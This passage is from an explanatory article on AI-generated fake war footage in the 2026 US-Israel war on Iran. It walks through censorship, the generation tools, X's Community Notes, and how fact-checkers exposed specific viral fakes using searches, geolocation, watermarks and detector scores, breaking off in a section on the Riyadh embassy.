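# AI-generated fakes in the 2026 US-Israel war on Iran

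## The war, the platforms and the tools

AI-generated fakes of the 2026 US-Israel war on Iran are videos, images and sound recordings made or altered with generative AI and presented as records of real events. They began to circulate within days of the first strikes on 28 February 2026, mostly on X, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. They showed burning towers and warships, ruined bases, and dead civilians. Some came from accounts seeking money or followers, and others from accounts with ties to a government. Many depicted events that never happened, while others exaggerated real attacks. The exaggerations were harder to dismiss because the war produced many real explosions and, for weeks, few pictures that outsiders could check.

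### The war from February to December 2026

The United States and Israel opened the war on the morning of 28 February with air and missile strikes across Iran. The first day's strikes killed Ali Khamenei, the country's supreme leader for more than three decades, and dozens of other senior figures. Within about an hour of the first announcement, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed at least 165 people, most of them young girls; Iranian media reported 180 dead. President Trump said on 7 March that Iran had done it. But US military investigators, who had not yet finished their work, had found that the missile was an American Tomahawk, according to a New York Times report of 11 March. Genuine pictures of the aftermath were later called fake.

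Iran responded the same morning with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host American forces. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the branch of Iran's military that runs its missile force, said it had targeted Al Udeid air base in Qatar, Ali Al Salem in Kuwait, Al Dhafra in the United Arab Emirates and the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet in Bahrain. A missile hit a Fifth Fleet service centre. In Dubai, a hotel on the Palm caught fire, and debris from an interception damaged the Burj Al Arab. On 1 March, a missile killed nine people in Beit Shemesh, Israel. The IRGC also claimed four missile hits on the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, which a US official denied. By the second day, social media users had good reason to believe that hotels, naval facilities and Israeli homes were burning, and had heard that a carrier was too.

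The fighting widened quickly. Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, entered the war on 2 March, and Iran claimed full control of the Strait of Hormuz on 3 March, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026), a chronology from China's state news agency. On 8 March Iran named Khamenei's son Mojtaba as the new supreme leader. Four months later he had still not appeared in public, according to ABC News' *Is an Iran deal ‘over’ and war back on?* (2026), and people believed he was in hiding after being injured in the opening strikes. On 3 April Iranian forces shot down an American F-15E fighter, and the United States lost more aircraft in the search for its two crew members.

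A two-week ceasefire between the United States and Iran began on 8 April, and Trump later extended it without an end date. The World Health Organization counted 3,375 Iranians dead and more than 33,000 injured, and the Pentagon counted 18 American service members dead (Al-Shalchi, 2026, *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched*). Israel and the Gulf countries recorded dozens of deaths. In Lebanon, which Israel did not consider part of the ceasefire, the fighting had killed more than 2,000 people by mid-April.

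The ceasefire did not end the war. Talks in Pakistan failed on 11 April, and the United States began a naval blockade. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding on 18 June that gave them 60 days to reach a final agreement. On 8 July, according to Xinhua, American forces struck 80 Iranian targets, Iran attacked 85 US military sites in Bahrain and Kuwait, and Trump declared the ceasefire over. The 60 days ended in August without a deal.

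At the end of November the two sides were still exchanging limited strikes, the blockade was in force and Iran was still claiming attacks on ships, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Basic facts about an attack could still stay in dispute for days. After a drone killed two Italian contractors in Kuwait on 26 November, Iran's foreign ministry denied responsibility and suggested a "false flag", an attack staged to put the blame on someone else. When an American F-16 went down over the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, US Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, took two days to publish a preliminary finding that another US aircraft had targeted it by mistake, ABC News reported. Fact-checkers were still debunking fake strike videos in October.

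### Why checked pictures were scarce

People checking whether a video of an explosion is real usually start by looking for another video of the same explosion. A large blast in a city ordinarily leaves dozens of recordings from different places, which they can compare. In this war, several governments, for different reasons, reduced the supply of such recordings.

Iran restricted internet access most severely. Amjadi (2026), in *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran*, counts 88 days of state-imposed blackout. Traffic stayed below 1% of its earlier level before climbing to 40% of the year's high on 26 May, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026). EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but its dates match Amjadi's count, since 28 February to 26 May is 88 days counting both dates. The authorities kept a restricted domestic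 network running, so Iranians could still reach approved domestic services, but almost nobody could post a video abroad. Access was only partly restored. In late June, users told Habibinia (2026), in *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks*, that Instagram and TikTok were still extremely difficult to reach, even with VPNs, which people use to get around blocks.

The blackout therefore covered the whole period of intensive bombing. Accounts friendly to the Iranian government kept posting to X, so people outside Iran saw plenty of material from those with a reason to shape the story and very little from ordinary residents of Tehran or Minab.

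Israel kept its internet on but controlled publication. Reporters had to submit footage and articles to the military censor, who could change or ban anything that revealed where missiles had landed or how well air defences were working. On 11 March, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders warned of a worsening crackdown on journalists in the Gulf and Jordan. Under a 2021 cybercrime law, the United Arab Emirates can jail people for at least a year for spreading rumours or false news online, and for at least two years during a crisis. Someone in Dubai with a phone video of a burning building could not be sure whether sharing it was legal.

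The United States seized web domains, threatened media outlets and pressed commercial satellite companies to delay or withhold images of the region. These actions considerably limited what the public knew. The Washington Post did not publish a count of damage at US military sites until 6 May, almost a month after the ceasefire began. Using satellite images, it found that Iranian strikes had damaged or destroyed at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment.

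All this changes how much the lack of a second video counts as evidence. If a clip shows a skyscraper in central Dubai in flames and no other recording turns up within a few hours, that is strong evidence against the clip, even under censorship, because thousands of people with working phones would have seen the fire and some would have posted. For a clip of an explosion in an Iranian town in March, the lack of other recordings is almost no evidence. Censorship also gave people who posted fakes a ready excuse, since they could say the authorities were hiding the damage, which was sometimes true.

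### What anyone could make

By early 2026, a person with no training in film or graphics could type a sentence such as "missiles hit a city at night, shaky phone video" and get a convincing video with sound a few minutes later. Four widely available tools illustrate the limits and the cost.

| Tool | Maker | Longest single clip | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | Google | 8 seconds, extendable in steps to over two minutes | $1.20 to $3.20 per clip at developer prices |
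| Sora 2 | OpenAI | 15 seconds, or 25 on the most expensive subscription | $1 for ten seconds at developer prices |
| Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | 15 seconds | Subscription of roughly $10 a month |
| Grok Imagine | xAI | 10 seconds | Part of a paid subscription |

All four could generate matching audio, which mattered for war videos because it could supply the delay between flash and bang, a siren or a frightened voice behind the camera. They could also start from a still image, so a user could take a real photograph of a known skyline, ask for an attack on it and get a clip with the buildings mostly in the right place. Image generators were cheaper still, and could alter a genuine picture as easily as invent one, such as by adding smoke and craters to a photograph of an intact base.

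The fakes reflected the tools' short clip lengths, so a video that runs for exactly eight or ten seconds, or a longer one that cuts to a new viewpoint at that interval, deserves a closer look. This is weak evidence on its own, because real footage of a missile strike is often just as short, people trim clips before posting them, and Veo's extension feature already allowed longer shots.

Some of the companies behind these tools marked their output. Sora put a visible moving logo on its videos, although programs that remove it appeared within days of the launch. Google uses an invisible watermark called SynthID, which slightly adjusts the pixels as the tool generates a picture. The adjustments form a pattern that Google's detector is trained to recognise and that generally survives cropping and compression. Since late 2025 anyone has been able to upload a file to Google's Gemini app and ask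 whether it contains the watermark.

A positive result means that a Google tool made or edited at least part of the file. The event may still have happened, because a real photograph sharpened with Gemini also carries the mark. A negative result means much less, since a fake could come from Sora, Seedance, Grok or a freely downloadable model that adds no watermark.

### How X decides what to show and what to correct

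X matters more here than its size suggests, because journalists, officials and military analysts use it to follow wars as they happen. Some years before the war, it also changed the signals users rely on to judge an account.

Until 2022 the company, then called Twitter, gave a blue check mark to prominent accounts after confirming who ran them. Since then the blue mark has come with a subscription, which costs about $8 a month in the United States. Governments and organisations can get grey and gold marks under separate rules. X asks subscribers for a confirmed phone number and looks for obvious signs of deception, but the blue mark is no longer evidence that an account calling itself a news monitor, for example, has any reporters. Paying gives an unknown account a badge that many readers still associate with authority, and extra reach, because subscribers' replies appear higher up.

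X also requires a subscription for Creator Revenue Sharing, the programme that pays eligible subscribers according to the engagement their posts receive. A fake that draws millions of viewers can earn its poster money, regardless of the poster's views on Iran.

The main correction system on X is Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, usually with a link to evidence, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. A simple majority is not enough to get a note onto the post. X tries to find notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful, and it does so with a model that predicts every rating as a sum:

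rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is the average of all ratings, and i(rater) is how generous a particular rater tends to be. The two f terms represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The model infers them from past ratings, without labels for which side anyone is on, and their product is large when the note's slant matches the rater's. The remaining term, i(note), is the helpfulness that shared viewpoint cannot explain. In the standard version of the published algorithm, X shows a note when i(note) reaches about 0.40.

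A note might say that a video of a burning Israeli city is AI-generated. If only supporters of Israel rate it helpful, the viewpoint term accounts for their ratings, i(note) stays low and the public never sees the note. If some of their usual opponents also rate it helpful, perhaps because it links to a detector result, i(note) rises and the note appears. This protects against one camp voting down the other's posts, but it takes time. Somebody has to write the note, enough people have to rate it and the right mixture of people has to agree, while the video keeps getting views. Agreement is harder to reach when a war divides raters along the same lines as the posts.

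### Terms for checking and for blame

AI-generated fakes were only part of the false material. Some of it was recycled footage, which is old or unrelated real material, or video game footage, presented as showing the war. For example, photographs of a May 2025 explosion in Port Sudan recirculated in March 2026 as supposed proof of an Iranian attack on the American base in Djibouti. A search for earlier copies of an image can expose recycled footage, but a newly generated fake has no earlier copy to find. An AI detector should find nothing wrong with the Port Sudan photographs, because AI did not generate them.

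Open-source investigation (OSINT) means establishing facts from public material such as posted videos, maps and satellite images. Its basic technique is geolocation, or finding where a picture was taken by matching what it shows to maps and other images. An investigator picks out fixed features, such as a tower, a bend in a road or the order of buildings along a waterfront, and looks for a spot from which they would all line up as they do in the picture. With a generated video, the search often fails in a way that can be evidence of fakery, such as when a famous building stands beside a street that does not exist.

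Attribution is a judgement, with supporting evidence, about who is behind an account or a fake. Showing that a picture is fake does not establish who made it. An inauthentic account hides or lies about who runs it. An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape opinion that conceals its source or uses inauthentic accounts. An embassy that posts a fake under its own name spreads a falsehood without hiding its source, and a man who runs several false "war news" accounts for advertising money may have no political aim. A fake that flatters Iran is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that Iran made it.

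The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the last term, "liar's dividend", for the advantage people gain by dismissing real evidence, such as real pictures, as fake because fakes are known to be common. This tactic works if the audience has seen enough fakes to find the accusation plausible, and it requires no technical skill or forged image.

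## How the most-viewed fake videos were exposed

In March 2026, fact-checkers in the United States, India, Australia, Thailand and Bosnia examined the same few viral videos of the war, mostly with free tools and similar checks. They searched for the earliest copy of a clip and for older footage that matched it, and compared its buildings, ships and terrain with the real ones. They looked for contradictions in the motion, light, sound and text, tested for watermarks, ran detection software, and checked whether independent cameras or reporters had recorded the same event. This order makes sense because a search takes a minute and can settle the matter, while most of the later steps give only a probable answer.

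Five clips show what each method of checking can do. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, tracked fake videos of a missile barrage on Tel Aviv and of the Burj Khalifa on fire in the first week of March. *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops* (Dale, 2026) lists clips of captured American soldiers and of panic at a Tel Aviv airport among the AI fakes that CNN had come across by 11 March. PC Gamer's *A War Thunder clip shared on social media as footage* covers the fifth, a video game clip in which a US warship shoots down an Iranian aircraft.

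| Clip | First known post | Reported reach | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile barrage on Tel Aviv | 2 March, Facebook and Instagram | BBC Verify: over 300 posts, shared tens of thousands of times | AI-generated |
| Burning Burj Khalifa | 2 March, X | BBC Verify: tens of millions of views | AI-generated |
| Iranian aircraft and US warship | 1 March, X | PC Gamer: over seven million views for one post | Video game |
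| Captured US soldiers | Still images by 3 March, video by 10 March, X | No count for the video | AI-generated, with a real shot of Trump cut in |
| Panic at a Tel Aviv airport | Unknown | No separate count | AI-generated, according to CNN |

### The earliest copy

Reverse image search finds web pages with the same picture or a similar one. To use it on a video, a checker saves a few clear frames and uploads each to a service such as Google Lens or TinEye. The checker then opens the oldest result and reads the caption and the account's other posts. The best outcome is an admission by whoever made the clip.

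The ten-second clip of a barrage on Tel Aviv shows smoke trails crossing a clear sky, then explosions in a densely built district with high-rises behind it. X accounts posted it on 3 March as footage of that day's attack. Malashenko (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show Real Bombing Of Tel Aviv In March 2026*, traced it for the American fact-checking site Lead Stories to linked Facebook and Instagram accounts, which had published it on 2 March. The caption on both was apparently the prompt for a video generator. It asked for "a distant vantage point overlooking Tel Aviv", faint sirens and a slight shake as the person filming adjusted the zoom. The caption ended with a notice that the video was made with AI for entertainment.

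Šehović (2026), in *AI Videos and Images Do Not Show Real Scenes From the War*, names the Facebook page as Vids Booster. Atkinson (2026), in *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation*, found the Instagram copy through a reverse image search. Alt News' *Documenting the war or fabricating it?* (2026) dates that copy to 3 March, perhaps only because it was already 3 March in India when it was posted.

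People who downloaded and reposted the clip left out its caption. Atkinson quotes a Facebook user who claimed instead that the footage "has been verified as genuine". One X post, by a self-described photojournalist, had about 3.8 million views when Alt News wrote about it on 9 March. X users who asked the platform's chatbot, Grok, often got the answer that the video was real. The clip that BBC Verify counted in more than 300 posts may be this one. The description fits, but BBC Verify did not link to the clip, and other fake videos of strikes on Tel Aviv were circulating the same week.

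The Burj Khalifa video shows the world's tallest building in flames and a crowd running towards it. Thai PBS Verify's *Video claiming Iranian 1,800-rocket attack on Dubai’s Burj Khalifa is AI‑generated* starts from a copy on X with only 50,000 views. X had credited another account beneath the video, and the Thai checkers followed that credit to a post by a user called "Mojtaba Khamenei", which already had a readers' note describing the video as AI-generated. Tereszcuk (2026), in *FAKE Video Shows Burj Khalifa On Fire Amid US Attack On Iran*, gives the account's handle, @MojtabaSpoof, and the post's date, 2 March. The user boasted of firing 1,800 missiles at the tower and hitting it with every one. The handle was a strong hint that the post was a joke, but people who reposted the video under their own names removed that hint.

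Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, examined an even earlier picture, a still image of the tower on fire shared on Facebook on 28 February. A video generator could have started from that image.

The oldest copy that a search finds may not be the first, and its uploader may have taken it from someone else. Search engines index little of WhatsApp, private accounts or deleted posts, and a faker can make matching harder by mirroring, cropping or laying text over the picture. An upload date is also weaker evidence than an admission. The Tel Aviv clip was online on 2 March, so it could not show the Iranian attack of 3 March, but the date alone would not have ruled out Iran's attack on the city on 1 March.

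### Older footage of something else

The same search can reveal that a clip is real but shows a different event. This happened often with claims about Ben Gurion, the main airport near Tel Aviv. Dale describes the airport-panic clip only as a video of people fleeing a supposed Iranian attack, and does not identify its first post or give a separate view count. Several other videos came with very similar claims.

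On 11 March an X account posted a video of "clashes now at Ben Gurion", supposedly between staff and Israelis desperate for tickets out of the country. *Video Does NOT Show Angry People At Ben Gurion Airport Throwing Things* (Payne, 2026) identified the scene as a brawl at a Jerusalem cinema in July 2025. Another video supposedly showed an aircraft attacked seconds before take-off from Ben Gurion. Full Fact's *Video showing plane evacuation was filmed in Denver, not Israel* (2026) identified it as an American Airlines plane in Colorado, also in July 2025. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM examined an Instagram video that supposedly showed civilians panicking after a missile attack on Israel, and two detectors flagged it as AI-generated. Because the clips had different origins, debunking one did not help viewers judge the next.

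When an AI-generated fake is reposted months later, a search for earlier copies can show that it is old. On 9 August an X account called "Iran Mil Updates" posted a video of Ben Gurion under bombardment. Annie Lab (2026), a fact-checking project at the University of Hong Kong, judged it likely to be AI-generated and found a copy on Facebook from 8 March. The earlier copy was enough to show that the video did not depict a new attack, but the same search would have found nothing in March.

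Some of the most-watched false footage came from video games. IBTimes UK's *How to Spot Fakes in Iran War Videos* reports a BBC finding that a clip of a missile striking an American fighter jet, viewed 70 million times, came from a game. On 3 April, the day Iran shot down an F-15E, an X account posted a video of an F-15 trying to dodge a missile. AFP's *Clip shows video game simulation, not US warplane downed in Iran* (2026) traces it to channels that had posted it on 28 February and described it as simulation gameplay. The earlier date was enough to rule out the April shootdown without analysing the images.

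A search that finds no earlier copies of a video does little to establish whether it is real, because genuine new footage, a new fake and a new recording of a video game would all have no earlier copies.

### Buildings, ships and terrain

Fact-checkers exposed the warship clip by trying to identify the ship. The 21-second video appeared on X on 1 March, according to PCGamesN's *Viral Iran conflict footage is actually just gameplay from War Thunder*. The clip shows a damaged American warship firing at an Iranian plane, which explodes and crashes nearby. The Daily Beast reported that a pro-Trump account posted it with the comment "I could watch this all day", and that Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, shared it with the words "Bye bye" before deleting his post.

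The news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) identified the ship as the USS Tennessee, a battleship that the US Navy retired in 1947. The plane appeared to be a Messerschmitt Me 163, a German rocket-powered fighter of the Second World War. PC Gamer reported that Konstantin Govorun, head of public relations at the company that makes the game War Thunder, agreed that the footage looked like theirs. A Community Note on the post, quoted by the San Antonio Current, said that the US Navy has no battleships in service.

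Fact-checkers also compared places in the videos with the real locations. Thai PBS Verify compared the burning tower with the Burj Khalifa on Google Maps and found clear differences in the lower part of the building. In *Fake Video Does NOT Show Supersonic Iranian Rockets Really Striking*, Thompson (2026) checked a supposed attack on the Tel Aviv marina and found that the waterfront did not look like Tel Aviv's and that a distinctive tower closely resembled a hotel in Dubai.

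Uniforms can help check a video that shows no buildings. A 16-second video that spread on X from 29 March showed bound soldiers sitting on a beach, and one user claimed that they were 43 Americans captured in the Strait of Hormuz. Annie Lab's *Video showing Iran’s capture of US and Israeli soldiers is AI-generated* (2026) points out that the soldiers wore Israeli flag patches. The patches disproved that claim but did not contradict another post, which called the men Israelis.

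If a fixed feature of a place looks different in a video than in a reference picture, that is close to conclusive evidence of a fake, as long as the picture is recent and the difference is too large to come from a wide-angle lens or an odd viewpoint. A match proves much less, since a faker can start from a real photograph of the street. A faker can also leave out anything a checker could look up. The first videos of captured soldiers showed little beyond kneeling men, flags and a portrait. The skyline in the video of the Tel Aviv barrage was blurred, and none of the fact-checks relied on it.

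### Motion, light, sound and text

AI-generated video can look plausible in each frame but be inconsistent from one frame to the next. People may merge, objects may vanish, or an effect may come before its cause. These errors are easier to spot when the video is paused or slowed down, and when it is watched again with the sound off.

In the Burj Khalifa video, BOOM saw people distort and merge, and Thai PBS Verify noticed that the flames cast no natural reflection on nearby glass. In the Tel Aviv barrage video, Malashenko found crumpled cars on a street that no missile had hit, and Atkinson saw a misshapen Israeli flag and warped solar panels. DW's *Debunking social media claims about the Iran war* (2026) describes a different Tel Aviv fake, with over a million views, in which rooftop antennas collapse before the missile arrives.

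Alt News examined a night-time clip, filmed from a balcony and supposedly showing Tel Aviv, in which the flash and sound of a distant strike arrive together. One copy had 1.4 million views. Sound travels about one kilometre in three seconds, so a microphone two kilometres from an explosion should pick up the bang about six seconds after the flash. The missing delay is good evidence that the soundtrack is false, but someone could have added false sound to real footage. The clip also shows one plume of smoke rising straight up while another drifts left.

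In *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*, a guide from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, Tuquero (2026) advises searching Google Maps for the names on shop fronts and street signs, because AI images often contain illegible writing or places that do not exist. Tuquero also warns against careless accusations of fakery.

The clues differ greatly in strength. An antenna that falls before the impact is nearly impossible to explain in a real recording. Whether smoke moves "unnaturally" is a matter of opinion, and few people know how smoke behaves at the top of an 828-metre tower. Judgements about behaviour are weaker still. Alt News cited the flat voices in the balcony clip and the fact that the person filming did not move after the blast, but frightened people do freeze. Smeared faces and edges are also weak evidence, because repeated uploading causes them in genuine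 videos.

Visual tips also go out of date quickly. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told Dale that even advice from a few months earlier no longer helped. He gave the example of checking for extra fingers, since current generators tend to get hands right. Fact-checkers still found bad hands occasionally. On the day CNN published Farid's remarks, Summers (2026), in *Old videos and AI fakes cloud Middle East conflict*, reported malformed fingers in still images of captured American soldiers. Normal hands therefore no longer suggest that an image is real, though a sixth finger is still good evidence that it is fake. Clip length has also become a less useful test. In 2025 Farid told PolitiFact to be suspicious of clips of eight seconds or less, but the video of the Tel Aviv barrage lasted ten seconds and would have passed.

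The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* cites a New York Times observation that real combat footage from this war was mostly shot at night and from far away, whereas the fakes looked like Hollywood action films, with mushroom clouds and glowing hypersonic missiles. A perfectly framed explosion is therefore suspicious, but duller footage can also be fake. The prompt for the Tel Aviv barrage asked for distance and an unsteady zoom. Bohemia Interactive, which makes the military game Arma 3, lists darkness, low resolution and exaggerated camera shake among the signs of game footage passed off as war, because they hide missing detail. A faker can also generate a scene twenty times and post only the version with no visible mistakes.

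### Visible and invisible watermarks

The fakes of captured American soldiers began as still images. MEAWW's *Are the images showing American soldiers detained in Iran real?* quotes an X post of 3 March claiming that Iran had captured members of Delta Force, an elite American unit. The pictures were spreading widely on 5 March, according to eWeek's *AI War Propaganda?* (2026). Full Fact's *Viral images of ‘US soldiers captured in Iran’ are AI-generated* notes that only uncropped versions showed the star-shaped logo of Google's Gemini in the corner. Checkers also found a SynthID watermark, which cropping had not removed.

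Around 7 March Ali Larijani, Iran's top security official, said that Iran had taken several American soldiers prisoner, which the US military denied. On 10 March the X account @lran_prees, spelled with a lower-case L instead of a capital I, posted what it called an Iranian video of the captives. Payne (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Troops Captured In Iran*, ran the video through Gemini, which reported a SynthID watermark in the two scenes with soldiers, covering 15 of the 17 seconds. Between them was a real shot of Trump praying in the Oval Office. The watermark was strong evidence because it was found in the scenes that showed the supposed captives.

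Gemini also dated the prayer meeting to March 2025, but *Iran captures US soldiers?* (Sharon, 2026), which examined apparently the same montage for the Indian site NewsMeter, matched the prayer to a video released on 5 March 2026. Gemini's remarks about context are less reliable than its watermark result, which comes from a detector built to find one specific pattern. The remarks are ordinary chatbot output and need checking like any other.

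Two detectors suggested that OpenAI's Sora had made the Tel Aviv barrage video. If so, SynthID was no help in exposing it. BOOM reported that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said several fake war videos on X contained Sora metadata. Metadata is information stored in the file alongside the picture, and anyone can remove it by recording the screen.

### What a detector's score is worth

AI detectors are programs trained on many real and generated pictures until they can usually tell the two apart. The score indicates how closely a file resembles the generated examples. Malashenko ran the video of the Tel Aviv barrage through four detectors. Hive Moderation returned 98.3%, Sightengine 98%, Illuminarty 90.7% and AI or Not 79%. *Video Of Iranian Missiles Bombarding Tel Aviv Is AI-Generated* (Alphonso, 2026) reports a score of 99.3% from Hive. These results confirmed what checkers already knew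 from the video maker's own admission.

The important detection failure was the montage of captured soldiers, which Hive scored at 41.4%, "likely to be NOT-AI-generated", although most of it was fake. Payne took the score as a sign that the video mixed real and generated material, but that is probably not the whole explanation. If Hive had scored the 15 generated seconds high and the two real seconds at zero, a simple average would still have been above 80%. Sharon got 94.4% from Hive and 84% from Sightengine, apparently for the same montage. Differences in compression, or in how much of the video each checker uploaded, might account for the gap. A checker should therefore cut a montage into separate shots, test each one, and try a second copy if the first result is low.

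Other detector scores misled in less obvious ways. In late May an X account called @Netanyahu_News posted a video of an American strike on an Iranian drone carrier. The video carried the label "Made with AI", and the supposedly Iranian ship had American jets on its deck and a crew with American accents. *FAKE Video Shows U.S. Strike on Iranian Drone Carrier IRIS Shahid Bagheri* (Payne, 2026) reports that Hive rated it only 56.9% likely to be AI-generated. *Fake Video Does NOT Show Actual Images of Iran Shooting Down U.S* (Payne, 2026) describes the opposite error, in which a detector rated the F-15 clip of 3 April 88.5% likely to be AI-generated when it was apparently game footage. The score was still a useful warning that the clip was not real.

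How much a negative result should reassure anyone depends on how suspicious the clip was to begin with. Let p be the probability, before the test, that a clip is AI-generated, d the share of AI-generated clips that the detector catches, and f the share of other clips that it flags by mistake. After a negative result, the probability that the clip is AI-generated is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

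As an illustration, suppose a detector catches 80% of generated clips and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Nobody has measured these rates for this war's videos. If a clip has a 50% chance of being generated, a negative result lowers that to 17%. For a sensational clip from an unknown account, the starting probability might be 80%, and a negative result lowers it to 46%. If that clip comes from a new generator and the detector catches only half of that generator's output, the probability falls only to 68%.

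Even a perfect detector would have passed the brawl in the Jerusalem cinema and the burning plane in Denver, because both were real footage.

### Other cameras and independent reporters

The last check is whether anyone unconnected to the poster recorded the same event, and it worked best in Dubai. Tereszcuk found Reuters pictures of an undamaged Burj Khalifa taken after the Iranian attacks, and no news reports of missiles hitting it. Damage to the tower would have been visible even if UAE law discouraged people from posting about it.

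Even there, a careless search could have seemed to confirm the fake, because the similarly named Burj Al Arab really had suffered damage. EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reports that real videos showed smoke near the Burj Khalifa, while an AI clip showed a rocket blowing a hole in it. A second recording confirms a video only if it shows the same damage to the same building at the same time.

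The viral clip of a missile barrage on Tel Aviv was harder to expose because Iran did attack the city on 3 March, and Šehović notes that the news media carried authentic pictures of the damage. A reader who searched for "Tel Aviv missile attack" would have found reputable outlets confirming the attack, but their coverage did not authenticate the clip. Israel's military censorship could also explain why no footage of the barrage from another angle had appeared.

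When several news outlets run the same clip, they count as independent sources only if they did their own reporting. According to Alt News, the Times of India used the Tel Aviv clip in a video report, credited it to Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster, and warned that the footage was unverified. Another Indian outlet, Live Hindustan, presented the clip as true and cited no source. Fakers can also forge news coverage. In Bosnia, a Facebook user shared a collage of AI images of the attack under a CNN logo and a headline that CNN had never published.

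This check was almost useless for the video of the captured soldiers. If Iran had been holding American prisoners, it would have controlled every camera near them, so the absence of a second recording meant little. Only Iranian and American officials were in a position to know, and both had reasons to lie. Without the watermark and the man Sharon saw appear from nowhere, a careful reader in the second week of March could have said only that nobody had confirmed the video.

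## Real attacks made to look bigger, in Iraq and the Gulf

Iran and its allies really did attack American bases, an embassy and airports in Iraq and the Gulf, so a fact-checker who only writes "false" beside a fake picture of a burning American base can mislead people. Readers may conclude that no attack happened there. The same verdict on the video of the Burj Khalifa burning didn't carry this risk, because the tower never burned.

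### The fireball at Erbil

American forces have a base beside the international airport in Erbil, the capital of Iraq's Kurdistan region. *AI-Generated Images Falsely Linked To US-Israel-Iran Conflict* (Alphonso, 2026) quotes an X post of 1 March that read "the Iraqi resistance just lit up the US occupation base". The post included a picture of a massive explosion and thick smoke.

By the next morning, BBC Verify had found the real photograph the fake was based on. Gilder and Copeland set the two pictures side by side on the team's live page. The photograph, first shared online on 1 March, shows a cloud of smoke rising over the airport. The fake shows the same scene with an enormous fire and added objects, including two cranes.

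Either of two matching pictures could be the original, since AI can shrink a fire as well as enlarge one. Here the evidence indicated that the picture with the bigger fire was the altered one. Google's detector found a SynthID watermark in it, and oddly shaped structures on its right-hand side do not appear in recent photographs of the place. BBC Verify also thought the fireball unrealistic, though that is more a matter of judgement. A week later, in the AFP report *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war*, Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick (2026) also described an original with a far smaller fire and duller colours.

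Other fact-checkers did not report an original. Alphonso judged the picture synthetic after Hive gave it a score of 88.4% and Gemini detected a watermark, but told readers that the base had come under several drone and missile attacks. Atkinson examined an image, possibly the same one, that an Australian Facebook user described as the aftermath of a strike on an ammunition depot at a US base in Erbil. Atkinson found a watermark and called the image AI-generated, without mentioning the real attacks. The verdict was correct, but it could leave a reader thinking that Erbil had not been attacked.

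On 28 February smoke rose from the American base at Erbil airport and an Associated Press journalist heard explosions, according to Stars and Stripes (2026), a newspaper that covers the American military. The next day Saraya Awliya al-Dam, an Iraqi militia allied with Iran, claimed a drone attack on the American forces there, according to The New Region's *Pro-Iran militia attacks US military base in Erbil* (2026). The militia also claimed rocket strikes, according to *Iraqi militia group claims drone, rocket strikes in Erbil* by the Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw. Residents sent Rudaw videos of air defences destroying a drone in mid-air. Debris from one drone left a crater in a city street, where witnesses saw a fire. An AFP photographer photographed smoke near the airport.

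It is unclear from these accounts whether the smoke in the real photograph came from a hit on the base or from a drone shot down by the defences. The accounts also differ on who attacked. AFP attributes the 1 March strikes to Iran, but the militia claimed them. The only damage whose location reporters could identify was in the city. On 4 March drone debris fell on Erbil again and reportedly injured up to two people, a delivery driver and a child, according to Airwars (2026), which records civilian harm.

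Official claims can exaggerate an attack even without a picture. In a later round of fighting, the IRGC said it had destroyed a repair centre and equipment warehouses at the Erbil base, set fuel tanks on fire and killed "a number of the aggressors". Rudaw reported at least one interception and at least two explosions. A picture of burning fuel tanks would have done little to confirm the IRGC's statement, because someone could have faked it to match.

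The Erbil picture appears to be the best-documented fake of a strike in Iraq. Iraq's interior ministry said it had detected AI-made rumours and recirculated old clips, according to Alsumaria's *شائعات الذكاء الاصطناعي تتصاعد في العراق* ("AI rumours are rising in Iraq"). This warning is too general to help anyone judge a particular video from Baghdad or Basra.

### One watermark, two kinds of picture

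Like the Erbil picture, two pictures from Kuwait contained a SynthID watermark. One showed a real scene, and the other probably showed a place that does not exist.

The first photograph shows an American pilot, who has just parachuted from his jet, kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man. News outlets published it, although the pilot appears to have four fingers on each hand. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick report that AFP still found good evidence that the scene was real. A video of it had circulated since 2 March, satellite images confirmed the location, and reports that day said that Kuwait had shot down three American warplanes by mistake. AFP also found an earlier, blurry copy of the photograph on Telegram, which detection tools classified as real. Someone had probably used AI to sharpen it. The sharpening added made-up detail to the pilot's face, so the sharp version is not reliable for identifying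 him.

The other picture supposedly showed a wrecked American base. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* compared it with map images and found that the layout did not match. The charity concluded that AI had probably generated the whole picture. If the fixed features in a picture match the real place, an original photograph may exist and is worth looking for, but if they do not, the search will probably fail. The test is imperfect because AI can add things to a real photograph, as it added cranes at Erbil.

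A wholly invented picture of a ruined base is not evidence either way about damage to the real bases. The damage The Washington Post counted in May included hangars, barracks, fuel depots, aircraft and radar equipment, according to the version in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### The embassy in Riyadh

Two drones hit the US embassy in Riyadh in the early hours of 3 March. The Saudi defence ministry reported a "limited fire" and minor material damage. An X user soon posted an image of nearly the whole compound in flames, with the sarcastic comment "'Minor damage' according to US officials".

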